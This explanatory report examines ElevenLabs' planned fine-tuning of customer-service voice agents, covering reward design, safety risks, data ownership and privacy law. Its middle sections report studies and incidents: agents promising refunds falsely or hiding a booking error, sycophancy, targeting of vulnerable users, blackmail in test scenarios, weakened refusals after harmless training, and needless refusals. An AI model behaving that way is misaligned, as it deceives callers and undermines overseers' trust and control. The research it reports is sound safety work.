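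Meta had this problem on a much larger scale when it trained a chatbot to earn more "love" reactions, hearts that users can attach to a message (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). Only about 0.1% of messages got one. In a live test with a million prompts per version, one new version got 9.7% more hearts than the old one, but the 95% interval ran from about 1% to 19%.

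Frequent retraining makes false wins more likely. If the insurer tests 20 new versions that are no better than the current one, and each has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. A second trial of the apparent winner would catch most of these mistakes.

Callers also choose whether to leave a rating, which can bias the score no matter how many calls are collected. Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 callers are satisfied and 7.5% of them leave a rating, while 10% of the 2,000 dissatisfied callers do. The insurer gets 600 good ratings and 200 bad ones, a score of 75%, although 80% of callers are satisfied. Now suppose a new version ends its calls with a warmer goodbye, and 9% of the satisfied callers leave a rating. The score rises to 78% (720 of 920), although the number of satisfied callers hasn't changed.

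Meta's hearts were similarly uneven. They clustered in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave them when a conversation was ending. An insurer whose ratings come mostly from easy renewals would learn little from them about disputed claims. It could have staff grade a random sample of recorded calls, including those nobody rated.

### A refund call

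Suppose a caller wants a full refund on a policy she bought 35 days ago. The insurer gives full refunds only in the first 14 days and after that refunds the unused months. During training, the model tries four replies, and software predicts the caller's satisfaction with each on a scale from 0 to 1. The advantage, calculated as in GRPO, determines whether training makes a reply more or less likely. The scores here are invented.

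| Reply | True? | Predicted satisfaction | Advantage | Advantage if false replies score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the full refund and stops there | Yes | 0.2 | −1.6 | 0 |
| Promises the full refund | No | 0.9 | +1.2 | −0.8 |
| Says Finance is reviewing it, though nobody has asked Finance | No | 0.7 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| Explains the rule and offers to refund the unused months | Yes | 0.6 | 0 | +1.6 |

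If satisfaction is the only target, training favors the two false replies, because the caller rates the call before she finds out that no money is coming. If the software also checks each reply against the refund rules and the tool records, and gives false ones a zero, the best honest reply gets the highest score.

*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) tests agents on similar cases. In one, a customer demands a refund far above the agent's limit, and the wrong replies are to promise it or to claim that Finance has the request. In another, which tests agreeableness, a customer claims in a support ticket that an employee already agreed to a full refund. In a third, the company instructs the agent never to admit that a refund was denied and to say that Finance has the request. Better training data wouldn't fix this last problem, because it starts with the company's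 instructions.

A model trained on customers' feelings can learn to satisfy them without making false promises. *EIBench* (2026) describes a simulated customer who demands a full refund 35 days after a purchase, though the limit is 14 days, and threatens bad reviews. The original model repeated the policy every turn, and the customer became angrier. After training, the model acknowledged his feelings, asked what was really wrong and offered a solution within the policy, which he accepted. This is a single example with a simulated customer.

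### When developers trained on users' reactions

A model is reward hacking when it raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) deliberately produced this behavior by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see, just as callers can't see a phone agent's tools. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip.

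In another setting, simulated users asked for personal advice, and only 2% of them would reward the model for encouraging harmful behavior. The model learned to recognize those users from their background and gave the rest appropriate advice. This would be hard to detect from an average score, because in the insurer's trial 2% of callers would supply only about 16 of the 800 ratings, and those 16 would be favorable.

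The remedies Williams and colleagues tried only partly worked. Adding general safety examples helped little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having a second model remove harmful conversations from the data stopped the false claims about bookings, but the trained model then steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) often showed no change. The researchers designed the simulated ratings to be exploitable and used models that are now old, so the study shows that these problems can happen but doesn't establish how often they do with real customers.

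Han and colleagues trained three versions of Meta's chatbot with a reward that combined helpfulness, safety and predicted heart reactions from real users. The versions differed only in how much weight the reward gave to the predicted hearts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts in the live test | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
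| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart. The model trained with the higher weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly when a user's message was unclear, and both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The software that predicted hearts also gave low scores to some proper refusals, because users seldom give refusals a heart. At the lower weight, the researchers saw no repetitive goodbyes and only a small loss of helpfulness, so giving satisfaction a modest weight alongside other goals may work.

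The best-known failure was an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's early diagnosis in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which combined with other changes to weaken the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Because several changes were made together, nobody can say how much of the problem came from the ratings.

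Before release, OpenAI's offline tests looked good, and users in a small live trial liked the model. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the trial users' reactions. The problem was clear by Sunday, 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. It has since said that it will block releases over behavior problems even when live trials look good.

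An insurer could copy the rollback by keeping the previous model ready to use. But falling ratings would be a poor trigger for switching back, since ratings may rise while the agent misleads people. Better triggers would be refund promises with no matching record, repeat calls about the same problem, and formal complaints.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder failure in the training of Meta's social chatbots. Software trained to predict people's preferences rated the twelfth version's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on real users' prompts, up from the usual 50–65%, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testers. When Meta released that version, engagement depth was 2.9% lower than with the previous one. The team now aims for about 60%, treats anything above 65% as a warning, and watches for gaps between results on the two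 sets of prompts. Seven of the eight versions it released increased engagement, so repeated training on live data can work with close monitoring.

Nie and colleagues also avoided relying mainly on users' reactions and took their main reward from trained annotators' judgments. Users' reactions remained noisy even after heavy filtering, and the team calls their effective use in reinforcement learning an open question. CSAT ratings are noisy too, so an insurer would probably do better to base its reward on experienced staff's judgments and use the ratings as a check.

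### Several metrics and hard rules

Training on several outcomes makes reward hacking easier to notice. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a method that predicts several user behaviors over different periods instead of a single reaction, which helps its developers diagnose a hack and adjust the reward. For the insurer, these behaviors and outcomes might include the rating, whether the caller phones again within a week, and whether the promised refund arrives. If only the rating improves, the model may be hacking the reward, and somebody should listen to the calls to check.

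Training for accuracy instead of satisfaction would create a different problem. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) trained a customer support agent with rewards for claims that the company's documents or tool records supported. Only 8.6% of this agent's answers contained unsupported claims, the lowest rate among the versions tested. But it matched what the customer wanted in only 55.2% of cases, compared with 80.4% for a version trained to imitate filtered examples. An agent can evidently be accurate without being much help, so the insurer needs both measures.

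Some rules are too important to enforce only through the reward. *Optimizing Conversational Product Recommendation via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a compliance layer outside the model, which checks each action before the system carries it out and substitutes a safe response if the action breaks a rule. The insurer could block refunds above a set amount this way, however persuasive the caller is. Spoken promises are harder to block because the software would have to check each sentence before the text-to-speech model reads it. That check adds delay and might miss a vague promise such as "you'll be looked after".

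### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but later training can weaken those refusals even when its data contains nothing harmful. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on ordinary examples of using websites or writing code, then gave them both useful and harmful tasks.

| Model and training | Useful tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
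|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, websites | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, websites | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| GPT-4o mini, code | 41.1% → 70.2% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

The models probably completed more harmful tasks after training partly because they had become better at using websites. Qwen2.5 refused more often after training but still completed four times as many harmful tasks. Llama and Gemini, however, became less cautious, refusing far less often than before.

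An insurer's logs could have this effect because nearly all its callers are honest. A model trained on thousands of calls in which employees helped the caller might also help a man who says he is a policyholder's husband and wants her new address. Hahm and colleagues addressed this problem by starting the model's responses with a short, automatically chosen text that steers it toward refusing harmful requests. Refusals rose substantially, and performance on useful tasks fell by only 1.8%.

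Repeated retraining can add to the damage. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two small open-weight models on three harmless tasks in turn. Both models answered more harmful requests afterward, whatever the order of the tasks.

The researchers then mixed 500 safety examples into each task's 5,000 training examples. When they trained one model, Mistral-7B, to imitate the safe answers, the share of harmful requests it answered fell 51.1 points below its starting level, but its refusal rate for harmless requests that sounded harmful rose 53.4 points. A phone agent with that fault might turn away a widow asking about her late husband's policy. When they instead trained Mistral to keep its original output probabilities on the same examples, harmful answers fell by 5.4 points and needless refusals rose by 5.1. Combining the two methods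 raised needless refusals but left scores on the three tasks similar, so a company that tracks only task performance wouldn't notice the problem.

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, also affects safety. *DataRx* (2026) compared two rates, one ten times higher than the other. The higher rate usually gave better task accuracy but a much larger loss of safety. A supplier paid to improve one metric would be tempted to choose the higher rate.

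Models that take in speech directly have the same weakness. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, fine-tuned three of them on random samples of harmless spoken questions. Audio Flamingo 3's rate of harmful answers on one test rose from 7.7% to between 13.9% and 24.6%, depending on the sample size. Kimi-Audio's rate fell slightly with one sample but rose from 4.6% to 32.7% with a larger one, so a single safe result is weak evidence. A written safety instruction brought the rates close to zero. ElevenAgents transcribes speech before the language model receives it, so the studies of text models are more relevant to it.

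### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow task can occasionally change its behavior well beyond that task. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, and the model then sometimes expressed a wish to harm people when answering unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the rate of misaligned answers was about 20% on eight questions that Betley's team selected afterwards, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

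Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code, twice each. They compared each model with a copy trained on secure code to separate the effect from the ordinary side effects of fine-tuning. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times. Three others became misaligned once. The model that replaced GPT-5.4 at Keeta has 31 billion parameters, so this risk may be small for the models a business is likely to fine-tune.

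The misalignment also appeared late, after the models had learned most of the task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. But in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), changing the learning schedule didn't produce clearly better-behaved models that fitted the training data equally well. The two results are compatible if models behave better because they fit the data slightly less well. The cause of the misalignment is still disputed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also warns that measured rates depend heavily on the format of the answers.

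Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which training on examples of reward hacking caused emergent misalignment, as training on insecure code had, though the effect was weak or absent in two smaller models. Reward hacking is more relevant than insecure code to an insurance company's customer service agent. If the agent learns to win ratings dishonestly, it might pick up other bad habits too. None of these experiments trained a customer service agent on satisfaction ratings, so this remains a possibility to test for.

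Removing bad examples from the training data may not be enough to prevent harmful behavior. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on synthetic examples of tool use and tested whether it would leak information in a fictional scenario. The training raised the leak rate from 4.6% to about 24%, and filtering out harmful actions didn't meaningfully lower it. Even training on examples that were harmless from the start raised the rate to 15.5%. However, the model showed no scheming in a separate test.

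### Keeping some tests out of training

Training a model on cases similar to a test it failed may only partly fix the fault. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put one of Anthropic's Claude models in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmail. Training on about 10,000 similar cases in which the model behaved well lowered its failure rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more data to about 1%.

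Training on cases like the test didn't reduce bad behavior in separate automated audits. It mostly improved the test result, which made the test less useful for finding problems. A quite different dataset, in which the model advised people facing ethical dilemmas, gave the same improvement with about 1/28 of the data and did better in an automated audit. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model the reasons for good behavior often works better than giving it examples alone.

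If the insurer finds its agent promising refunds it can't give, it could correct those calls and train the agent on them. The agent would then do better on the refund test, but it might still promise that a claim will be paid by Friday. The insurer should therefore keep a set of audits that neither it nor ElevenLabs uses for training, and that covers situations the corrected calls don't. People should write new audits from time to time, because choosing between versions of the agent by their audit results gradually turns the audits into a training target too.

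### What ElevenLabs has promised

Among these remedies, using several metrics is the one ElevenLabs' announcement comes closest to offering. Murphy writes that each business can pick the "metrics" that matter to it, but he doesn't explain whether training would balance several at once or what would happen if one rose while another fell. ElevenLabs' researchers will work on each project, but Murphy doesn't promise that anyone will review calls or approve a new version before it goes live.

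He doesn't mention hard rules outside the model, held-out audits or rollback in his account of fine-tuning. ElevenLabs might still provide them, in the service or elsewhere in ElevenAgents. The service wasn't on sale in early December 2026, so it had no public record of success or failure. A buyer could ask who has the authority to stop a release when ratings are up but reviewers are uneasy, as OpenAI's testers were.

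## Who can get it, and what happens to the data

Staniszewski previewed the fine-tuning service on 11 November and said it would arrive in "the coming months". By 6 December 2026 there was still no sign of a price, documentation, a sign-up page or a named customer. Murphy doesn't mention which plans will include it, how many conversations a customer needs, where it will be available or which language models it will cover.

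The first customers will probably be those on the Enterprise plan, who negotiate their own contracts and prices. Small businesses that use Reception, a ready-made version of ElevenAgents for answering calls and taking bookings, may wait longest. ElevenLabs chooses the models for them under its *ElevenAgents Terms* (2026).

The language models that ElevenLabs fine-tunes may be Qwen models, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. This is a guess based on one mention, in ElevenLabs' *Zero Retention Mode (Enterprise)*, of Qwen models that ElevenLabs hosts itself. A model it already runs would be convenient to train.

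### What is on sale now

A business that wants fine-tuning today can buy Professional Voice Cloning, and the number of clones depends on the plan. The prices below come from ElevenLabs' *Flexible pricing for your needs*, as listed shortly before the summit, and exclude tax.

| Plan | Price per month | Professional voice clones |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | None |
| Starter | $6 | None |
| Creator | $22 | 1 |
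| Pro | $99 | 1 |
| Scale | $299 | 3 |
| Business | $990 | 10 |
| Enterprise | Negotiated | Negotiated |

Customers on older versions of the Scale plan get one clone, and those on older versions of the Business plan get three. ElevenLabs also gives an extra slot to anyone who shares a clone in its public voice library and has it marked "Studio Quality", but a company with an exclusive brand voice won't want to share it.

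The actor who voices the insurer's phone agent could therefore make his clone on a $22 plan. If he drops below Creator, the clone stays in his account but stops working until he upgrades again. The insurer might prefer to pay for his subscription.

### Leaving with a trained model

Customers can't export a voice clone, though other companies' software can use it through ElevenLabs' API. An exported clone would probably be useless, since it needs the speech model it was trained on, which ElevenLabs keeps private.

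If ElevenLabs uses LoRA, a fine-tuned language model would be technically easy to export. The insurer's part might be a file of about 90 megabytes, which the insurer could run with a publicly downloadable base model. Whether the insurer is allowed to export it would depend on the license and the contract.

The license usually allows this. Alibaba has released many Qwen models under Apache 2.0, which lets people modify a model, sell services based on it and distribute it if they keep the license text and notices. Meta's license for Llama 3.1 also permits commercial fine-tuning, but it requires the largest companies to ask for permission and anyone who distributes a modified model to start its name with "Llama". Neither license requires ElevenLabs to give the insurer a copy of the weights.

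The contract is less clear. ElevenLabs' *Terms of Service (non-EEA)* (2026), last revised a month before the summit, apply outside the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland and the UK. Customers keep the rights to their input and output, but "output" excludes ElevenLabs' own models. The terms give ElevenLabs a license to a voice clone "to the extent" that the customer has any rights in it, but don't settle who owns the clone.

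The clauses on content and ownership don't mention a language model trained for one customer. ElevenLabs could argue that such a model is one of its own, and the insurer could reply that the model's value comes from the insurer's calls. The agent terms have a category for models that customers bring themselves, but it covers only models obtained "independently of the Services", so a model that ElevenLabs trained probably wouldn't qualify.

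The feedback clause in the terms could also cause trouble. It defines feedback as comments, ideas and other information about ElevenLabs or its services, and lets ElevenLabs use it for any purpose, treat it as non-confidential and own the improvements it makes from it. In a fine-tuning project, the insurer's best claims handlers might spend weeks explaining to ElevenLabs' researchers why certain replies were wrong. Read broadly, the clause could cover those explanations, which may be the most valuable thing the insurer contributes.

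A project of this size will presumably have a signed contract, which can change all this. The contract should settle who owns the trained weights, whether the insurer gets a copy, and whether ElevenLabs may use them for other insurers. The copy matters because ElevenLabs can withdraw a language model from its platform without breaching the agent terms, for example when a regulator or the model's provider requires it. An insurer with the adapter and the exact version of the base model could run the model elsewhere. The insurer should also get the training data and tests, since it will need them for the next base model.

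The insurer should negotiate liability too. The standard terms cap ElevenLabs' liability at the greater of the last 12 months' fees and $100, and require customers to cover claims arising from their agents. If training teaches the agent to promise refunds the insurer doesn't owe, the insurer would bear most of the cost, even though ElevenLabs' researchers helped train it.

### Whether ElevenLabs trains its own models on the calls

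Under the general terms, customers by default give ElevenLabs a perpetual, irrevocable license to use their content to improve its services and develop new ones. They can opt out in the "Data use" menu of their account, but the opt-out doesn't affect earlier uses or anything that came from them. ElevenLabs can keep any model it has already trained on the insurer's calls, so the insurer should opt out before its first call.

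Opting out shouldn't prevent the insurer from having its own model fine-tuned. The opt-out has an exception for uses necessary to provide the service to the customer, which seems to cover a fine-tuning project. But the wording predates the announcement, so the contract should make clear that ElevenLabs may use the data to train only the insurer's model.

*Does ElevenLabs train on your data?*, a page from the independent tracker BAA Atlas, reports that ElevenLabs doesn't train on data from business, enterprise and API customers. The license in the public terms makes no such exception, so the insurer should check whether its own contract does. ElevenLabs is clearer that its agreements forbid the outside companies supplying language models to ElevenAgents from training on customers' content.

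Business customers also have ElevenLabs' *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), which lets ElevenLabs process callers' personal data only on the customer's instructions or as data protection law expressly permits. But the addendum defines those instructions as whatever is in the agreement, and the standard agreement includes the license to improve ElevenLabs' services, so the insurer is less protected than it seems. Where US privacy laws apply, the addendum adds a stricter rule against combining one customer's personal data with data from other sources, with some exceptions.

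In the same addendum, ElevenLabs promises to delete an enterprise customer's content within 30 days of the contract's end, but it doesn't mention trained weights. If the insurer leaves, ElevenLabs might delete its recordings but keep a model trained on them, or the insurer might lose the model too. ElevenLabs' *Data Processing Addendum* (2026) replaced this version in April, so the insurer should check the current wording.

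Customers in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK have separate general terms. An older version, *Terms of Service (EEA)* (2024), gave ElevenLabs a license to customers' content for a period set by the contract instead of forever, but it too let the company use that content to improve its services unless customers opted out.

### Zero retention and health data

ElevenLabs offers Zero Retention Mode to selected enterprise customers, mainly in healthcare and banking. It deletes most data as soon as a request is complete. According to ElevenLabs' *Zero Retention Mode (per-agent)*, the company stores no recordings of an agent's calls and no transcripts containing personal details when the mode is on.

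This conflicts with the November plan, because ElevenLabs can't train on calls it has deleted. But ElevenAgents can still send information about each call to the customer's server when the call ends, through an automatic message called a webhook. The insurer could store this information, remove personal details, and later give ElevenLabs a selection for training.

Once it does so, Zero Retention Mode no longer protects that selection. The mode covers only eligible requests to ElevenLabs' API and specifically excludes files that customers share with the company by other means. The project would need its own rules on who may open the files and when ElevenLabs must delete them.

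ElevenLabs' existing fine-tuning products give some idea of what those rules might be. The company doesn't offer zero retention for voice cloning, because it has to store the clone to generate speech. When customers fine-tune its music model, it keeps the training data for 30 days and the trained model for longer. A similar rule for calls would be reasonable, though 30 days may be too short for a service that keeps retraining and needs its old examples.

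Health data is the hardest case. In the US, HIPAA, the federal medical privacy law, requires a hospital or health insurer to sign a special contract with a supplier before giving it patients' data. ElevenLabs offers this contract only on its Enterprise plan and says the contract covers an agent only while Zero Retention Mode is on. A hospital that turns the mode off to collect logs for training is no longer allowed to send protected health information through that agent.

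The hospital could collect transcripts on its own servers and remove the identifying details before using them for training. HIPAA lists 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most dates and voiceprints, and a record without them generally falls outside the law if the hospital doesn't know of another way to identify the patient. Removing identifiers is practical for transcripts but much harder for audio, so a hospital could more easily train its agent's language model than a transcription model. If it left the identifiers in, it would need a contract with ElevenLabs that specifically covers training.

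### What callers have to know

The agent terms require the insurer to tell callers, before the conversation starts, that they are talking to an AI and that ElevenLabs and its suppliers process the call. If the call is being recorded, the insurer must tell them that too. If the law requires consent, the insurer must keep proof of it for at least five years. The required notice doesn't mention training, so an insurer that copies it word for word won't have told callers about that use.

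This omission matters in the EU because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to collect personal data for specific purposes, tell people those purposes, and have a legal basis for each. The insurer's contract with the caller can justify handling a renewal call, but not training a model, because the insurer doesn't need to train one to renew her policy. For training, it would probably rely on "legitimate interests", which means showing that it has a real interest in a better agent, that it needs this data to get one, and that the caller's interests don't outweigh its own. The alternative is to ask for consent, which some callers will refuse.

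Old recordings are harder to use. If the insurer recorded calls to settle disputes and now wants to train on them, it generally has to show that the new purpose is compatible with the old one. That depends on how the two purposes are connected, what callers would expect and how sensitive the data is. The insurer must also tell callers about the new purpose before training starts, so a company that plans to use the service in 2027 might change its notice to callers now.

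A caller who describes a back injury is giving the insurer health data, and legitimate interests aren't enough to justify using it. The insurer would need one of the GDPR's narrower exceptions, most likely explicit consent, or have to leave such calls out. ElevenLabs' 2025 addendum marks sensitive data as "N/A" in its description of the data transferred abroad, so the company seems to assume that customers won't send any.

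When ElevenLabs trains the insurer's model on the insurer's instructions, the GDPR treats it as a processor, and the insurer remains responsible for the purpose. If ElevenLabs also uses the calls for its own general models, it becomes a controller for that use. It then needs its own legal basis, and the insurer needs one for handing over the calls, which is another good reason to opt out.

### Voiceprints in Illinois

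The best-known American law on biometric data, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, covers voiceprints. Before collecting one, a company must explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Since a 2024 amendment, repeated collection from the same person by the same method counts as one violation, but 10,000 callers could still claim $10 million for negligent violations.

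The risk comes from software that measures a voice in a way that could identify the speaker, since an ordinary recording or transcript isn't a voiceprint. Some programs that separate the speakers in a recording measure voices in a similar way, using the same kind of comparison that researchers use to score cloned voices. The courts haven't drawn a precise line. In 2022 a federal judge in Illinois let a customer's claim against McDonald's go ahead because the customer had plausibly alleged that a voice assistant taking drive-through orders analyzed voices in a way that could identify the speaker.

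A phone agent can't easily give written notice during a call, though it could text the caller a link. The law exempts financial institutions covered by a federal privacy statute, which probably includes most insurers, but a retailer using the same agent would not be exempt, and ElevenLabs might not be either. The simplest precaution is to fine-tune the language model on transcripts and leave callers' voices out of the training data, but this isn't an option for a company that wants to train Scribe on its callers' accents.

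### Removing one caller from the weights

Suppose a caller asks the insurer to erase her data, and the GDPR gives her the right to it in this case. The insurer can delete her recording and transcript quickly, but it can't find her in the trained weights. Each step of training changes the weights roughly like this:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The gradient (the effect of small weight changes on the loss) depends on the current weights. If her call was in step 40, it changed the weights from which step 41 started, and so every later step. Subtracting the change made at step 40 therefore wouldn't produce the same model as training without her call. Researchers have developed faster approximate methods, known as machine unlearning, but it is hard to prove that they remove everything.

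The insurer may not have to remove anything. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, said in a December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting people's data from it, on purpose or by accident, is insignificant. A model trained on transcripts with names and addresses replaced might meet that test, but one that sometimes outputs a customer's address would not, and a regulator could order the company to retrain or even delete it.

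The reliable remedy is to retrain the model without her call. This is practical with a small adapter and a few thousand examples, if someone has recorded which calls went into each version. The GDPR gives a company one month to act on a request, or three if it is complex, so a supplier that retrains from the base model every two months could leave her call out of the next version. But if each round starts from the previous round's weights, as at Keeta, ElevenLabs would have to return to the last version from before her call and repeat every round since, which takes more work the longer continuous optimization runs. Murphy doesn't explain how ElevenLabs would handle such requests.

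### The EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which affects customized agents, requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio to mark it so that software can recognize it as artificial. Dina (2026) reported in *ElevenLabs hires OpenAI's Ashley Kramer as its first chief revenue officer* that systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Newer systems had to comply from the start, and these may include Eleven v4, which was released in September.

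This duty falls mainly on ElevenLabs because it provides the speech system. Fine-tuning a voice shouldn't affect a mark that software adds after the model generates the audio. But if the model itself learned to produce the mark, further training could weaken it, and ElevenLabs would need to test each customized voice. The Act requires marks to be robust only as far as is technically feasible, and they are hard to preserve over a phone line, which removes high frequencies.

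The other part concerns general-purpose models, such as the language models in the November plan. Their providers have to document how they trained them and publish a summary of the training data. Someone who modifies such a model can also become a provider, but under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines this generally happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing power the original took, the threshold is usually a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²².

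A common estimate of the computing power for training is:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

For a model with 31 billion weights, like the one at Keeta, and a billion tokens, or about a million five-minute calls, this gives 6 × 31 × 10⁹ × 10⁹ ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰. That is less than a hundredth of the lower bar. Reinforcement learning needs more computing power because the model also has to generate its attempts, but even ten times as much would be well below that bar. So neither the insurer nor ElevenLabs is likely to take on these duties by fine-tuning an agent's language model. If one of them did, the duties would cover only the modification, such as documenting the new training data.

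## How other suppliers let customers customize speech models

Businesses can already buy most of the parts of a customized phone agent from other companies, without waiting for ElevenLabs. Microsoft and Cartesia, a speech company, fine-tune a voice model on a customer's recordings. OpenAI and xAI copy a voice from a clip of a minute or two. Mistral's transcription models accept lists of expected terms, and NVIDIA publishes a speech-to-text model that companies can fine-tune themselves.

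Customers have more choices for the language model. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells fine-tuning of its own closed models, while Thinking Machines Lab and Together AI rent out the machines and software for training open-weight ones. Google has released OpenRL, open-source software for companies that want to train on their own machines.

| Product | Part customized | Do weights change? | What the customer supplies | Access and price | Who holds the result |
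|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, November plan | Voice models and language model | Yes | Data from live deployments | Staff-led; not yet on sale | Not stated |
| Microsoft professional voice | Voice | Yes | Recordings, at least 300 utterances for several styles | Self-service after approval; billed by training time | Microsoft |
| Cartesia professional clone | Voice | Yes | Recordings | Self-service; $49 a month at launch | Cartesia |
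| OpenAI, voice from a recording | Voice | Apparently not | Up to 60 seconds, plus recorded consent | Eligible customers, through sales | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, voice from a description | Voice | Apparently not | A written description | All API customers; free to create | OpenAI |
| xAI custom voice | Voice | Apparently not | Up to 120 seconds | US only, except Illinois | xAI |
| Mistral Voxtral Transcribe 3 | Transcription | No | Terms or free text | Self-service; $0.003 a minute for the small model | Mistral |
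| NVIDIA Nemotron | Transcription | Yes | Transcribed recordings | Do it yourself | The customer |
| AWS Nova 2 Lite | Language model | Yes | Examples or a way to score answers | Self-service | AWS |
| Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker | Mostly language models | Yes | Data and a training program | Self-service | The customer owns its content |
| Together AI | Language model | Yes | Data, with or without a training program | Self-service | The customer |
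| Google's OpenRL | Language model | Yes | Data, a training program and machines | Do it yourself | The customer |

"Apparently not" is an inference, because neither OpenAI nor xAI explains how its model copies a voice. But xAI tells customers they can use a voice immediately after uploading a sample, which leaves no time for training. OpenAI describes the recording as a reference for the model to replicate, much like the sample in ElevenLabs' instant cloning.

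### Trained voices at Microsoft and Cartesia

Microsoft's professional voice is the nearest equivalent to ElevenLabs' PVC. The insurer would first have to apply, because Microsoft restricts its professional and "personal" voices to eligible customers with approved uses, according to its *Custom Voice API reference*. In August 2026 customers still had to request access through a form, according to *Text to speech with the audio content creation tool*, a Microsoft page for Azure customers in China.

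After approval, the insurer follows the steps Microsoft lists for its current platform: it adds the speaker's recorded consent, uploads the recordings, trains the voice and puts it into service. According to Microsoft's *Train your professional voice model*, training takes about ten compute hours on average. All training methods have the same hourly price, but some need more hours.

Microsoft requires at least 300 general utterances for a voice with several speaking styles. At five seconds each, they total 25 minutes of speech, close to the half hour ElevenLabs asks for. The customer can then choose from styles Microsoft has prepared, which need no extra recordings, or add its own with at least 100 utterances each. An insurer could record its speaker reading 100 sympathetic lines for claims calls and use a brisker style for renewals. ElevenLabs recommends one style per clone and uses tags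 in the text for other variation, so Microsoft's method gives the insurer more control over the styles the voice is trained on but requires more planning before the recording session.

Microsoft can also make a voice speak languages that the recordings don't contain. In some cases, the accent depends on the mix of recordings. If a Hong Kong company trains a Cantonese voice and English makes up more than 10% of the accepted recordings, the voice will speak English with the speaker's own accent. Below that, it will have a native English accent. Microsoft calculates the share after rejecting faulty recordings, so the company could easily miss that a batch of bad English files had changed the accent.

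Each training run produces 100 test recordings, and customers can add up to 100 lines of their own for free. An insurer should use its own lines to test plan names and wording from its refusal letters. Microsoft doesn't offer this test for its multilingual voices or its newer HD voices, which use a language model and suit conversation better. A company that wants an HD voice for its phone agent therefore has to arrange its own listening test.

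Microsoft's updates seem less disruptive than ElevenLabs'. When Microsoft improves the engine that controls pronunciation, customers can update a trained voice for free, compare it with the old version and keep both. Existing custom voices also kept working after Microsoft retired three old training recipes in July 2025. But these engine updates are smaller changes than the move from Eleven v3 to v4. HD voices use a separate training method, so a company with an older type of Microsoft voice would presumably have to train again to get one.

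As of September 2025, Microsoft's *Custom Voice* also offered a premium service in which Microsoft staff helped design the voice's persona, choose the speaker, supervise the recording, train the model and test it. Customers could run the finished voice on Azure, on their own premises or on local devices. ElevenLabs' promise of researchers who work with each customer is therefore not new for voices, though Microsoft's staff worked from studio recordings rather than live calls.

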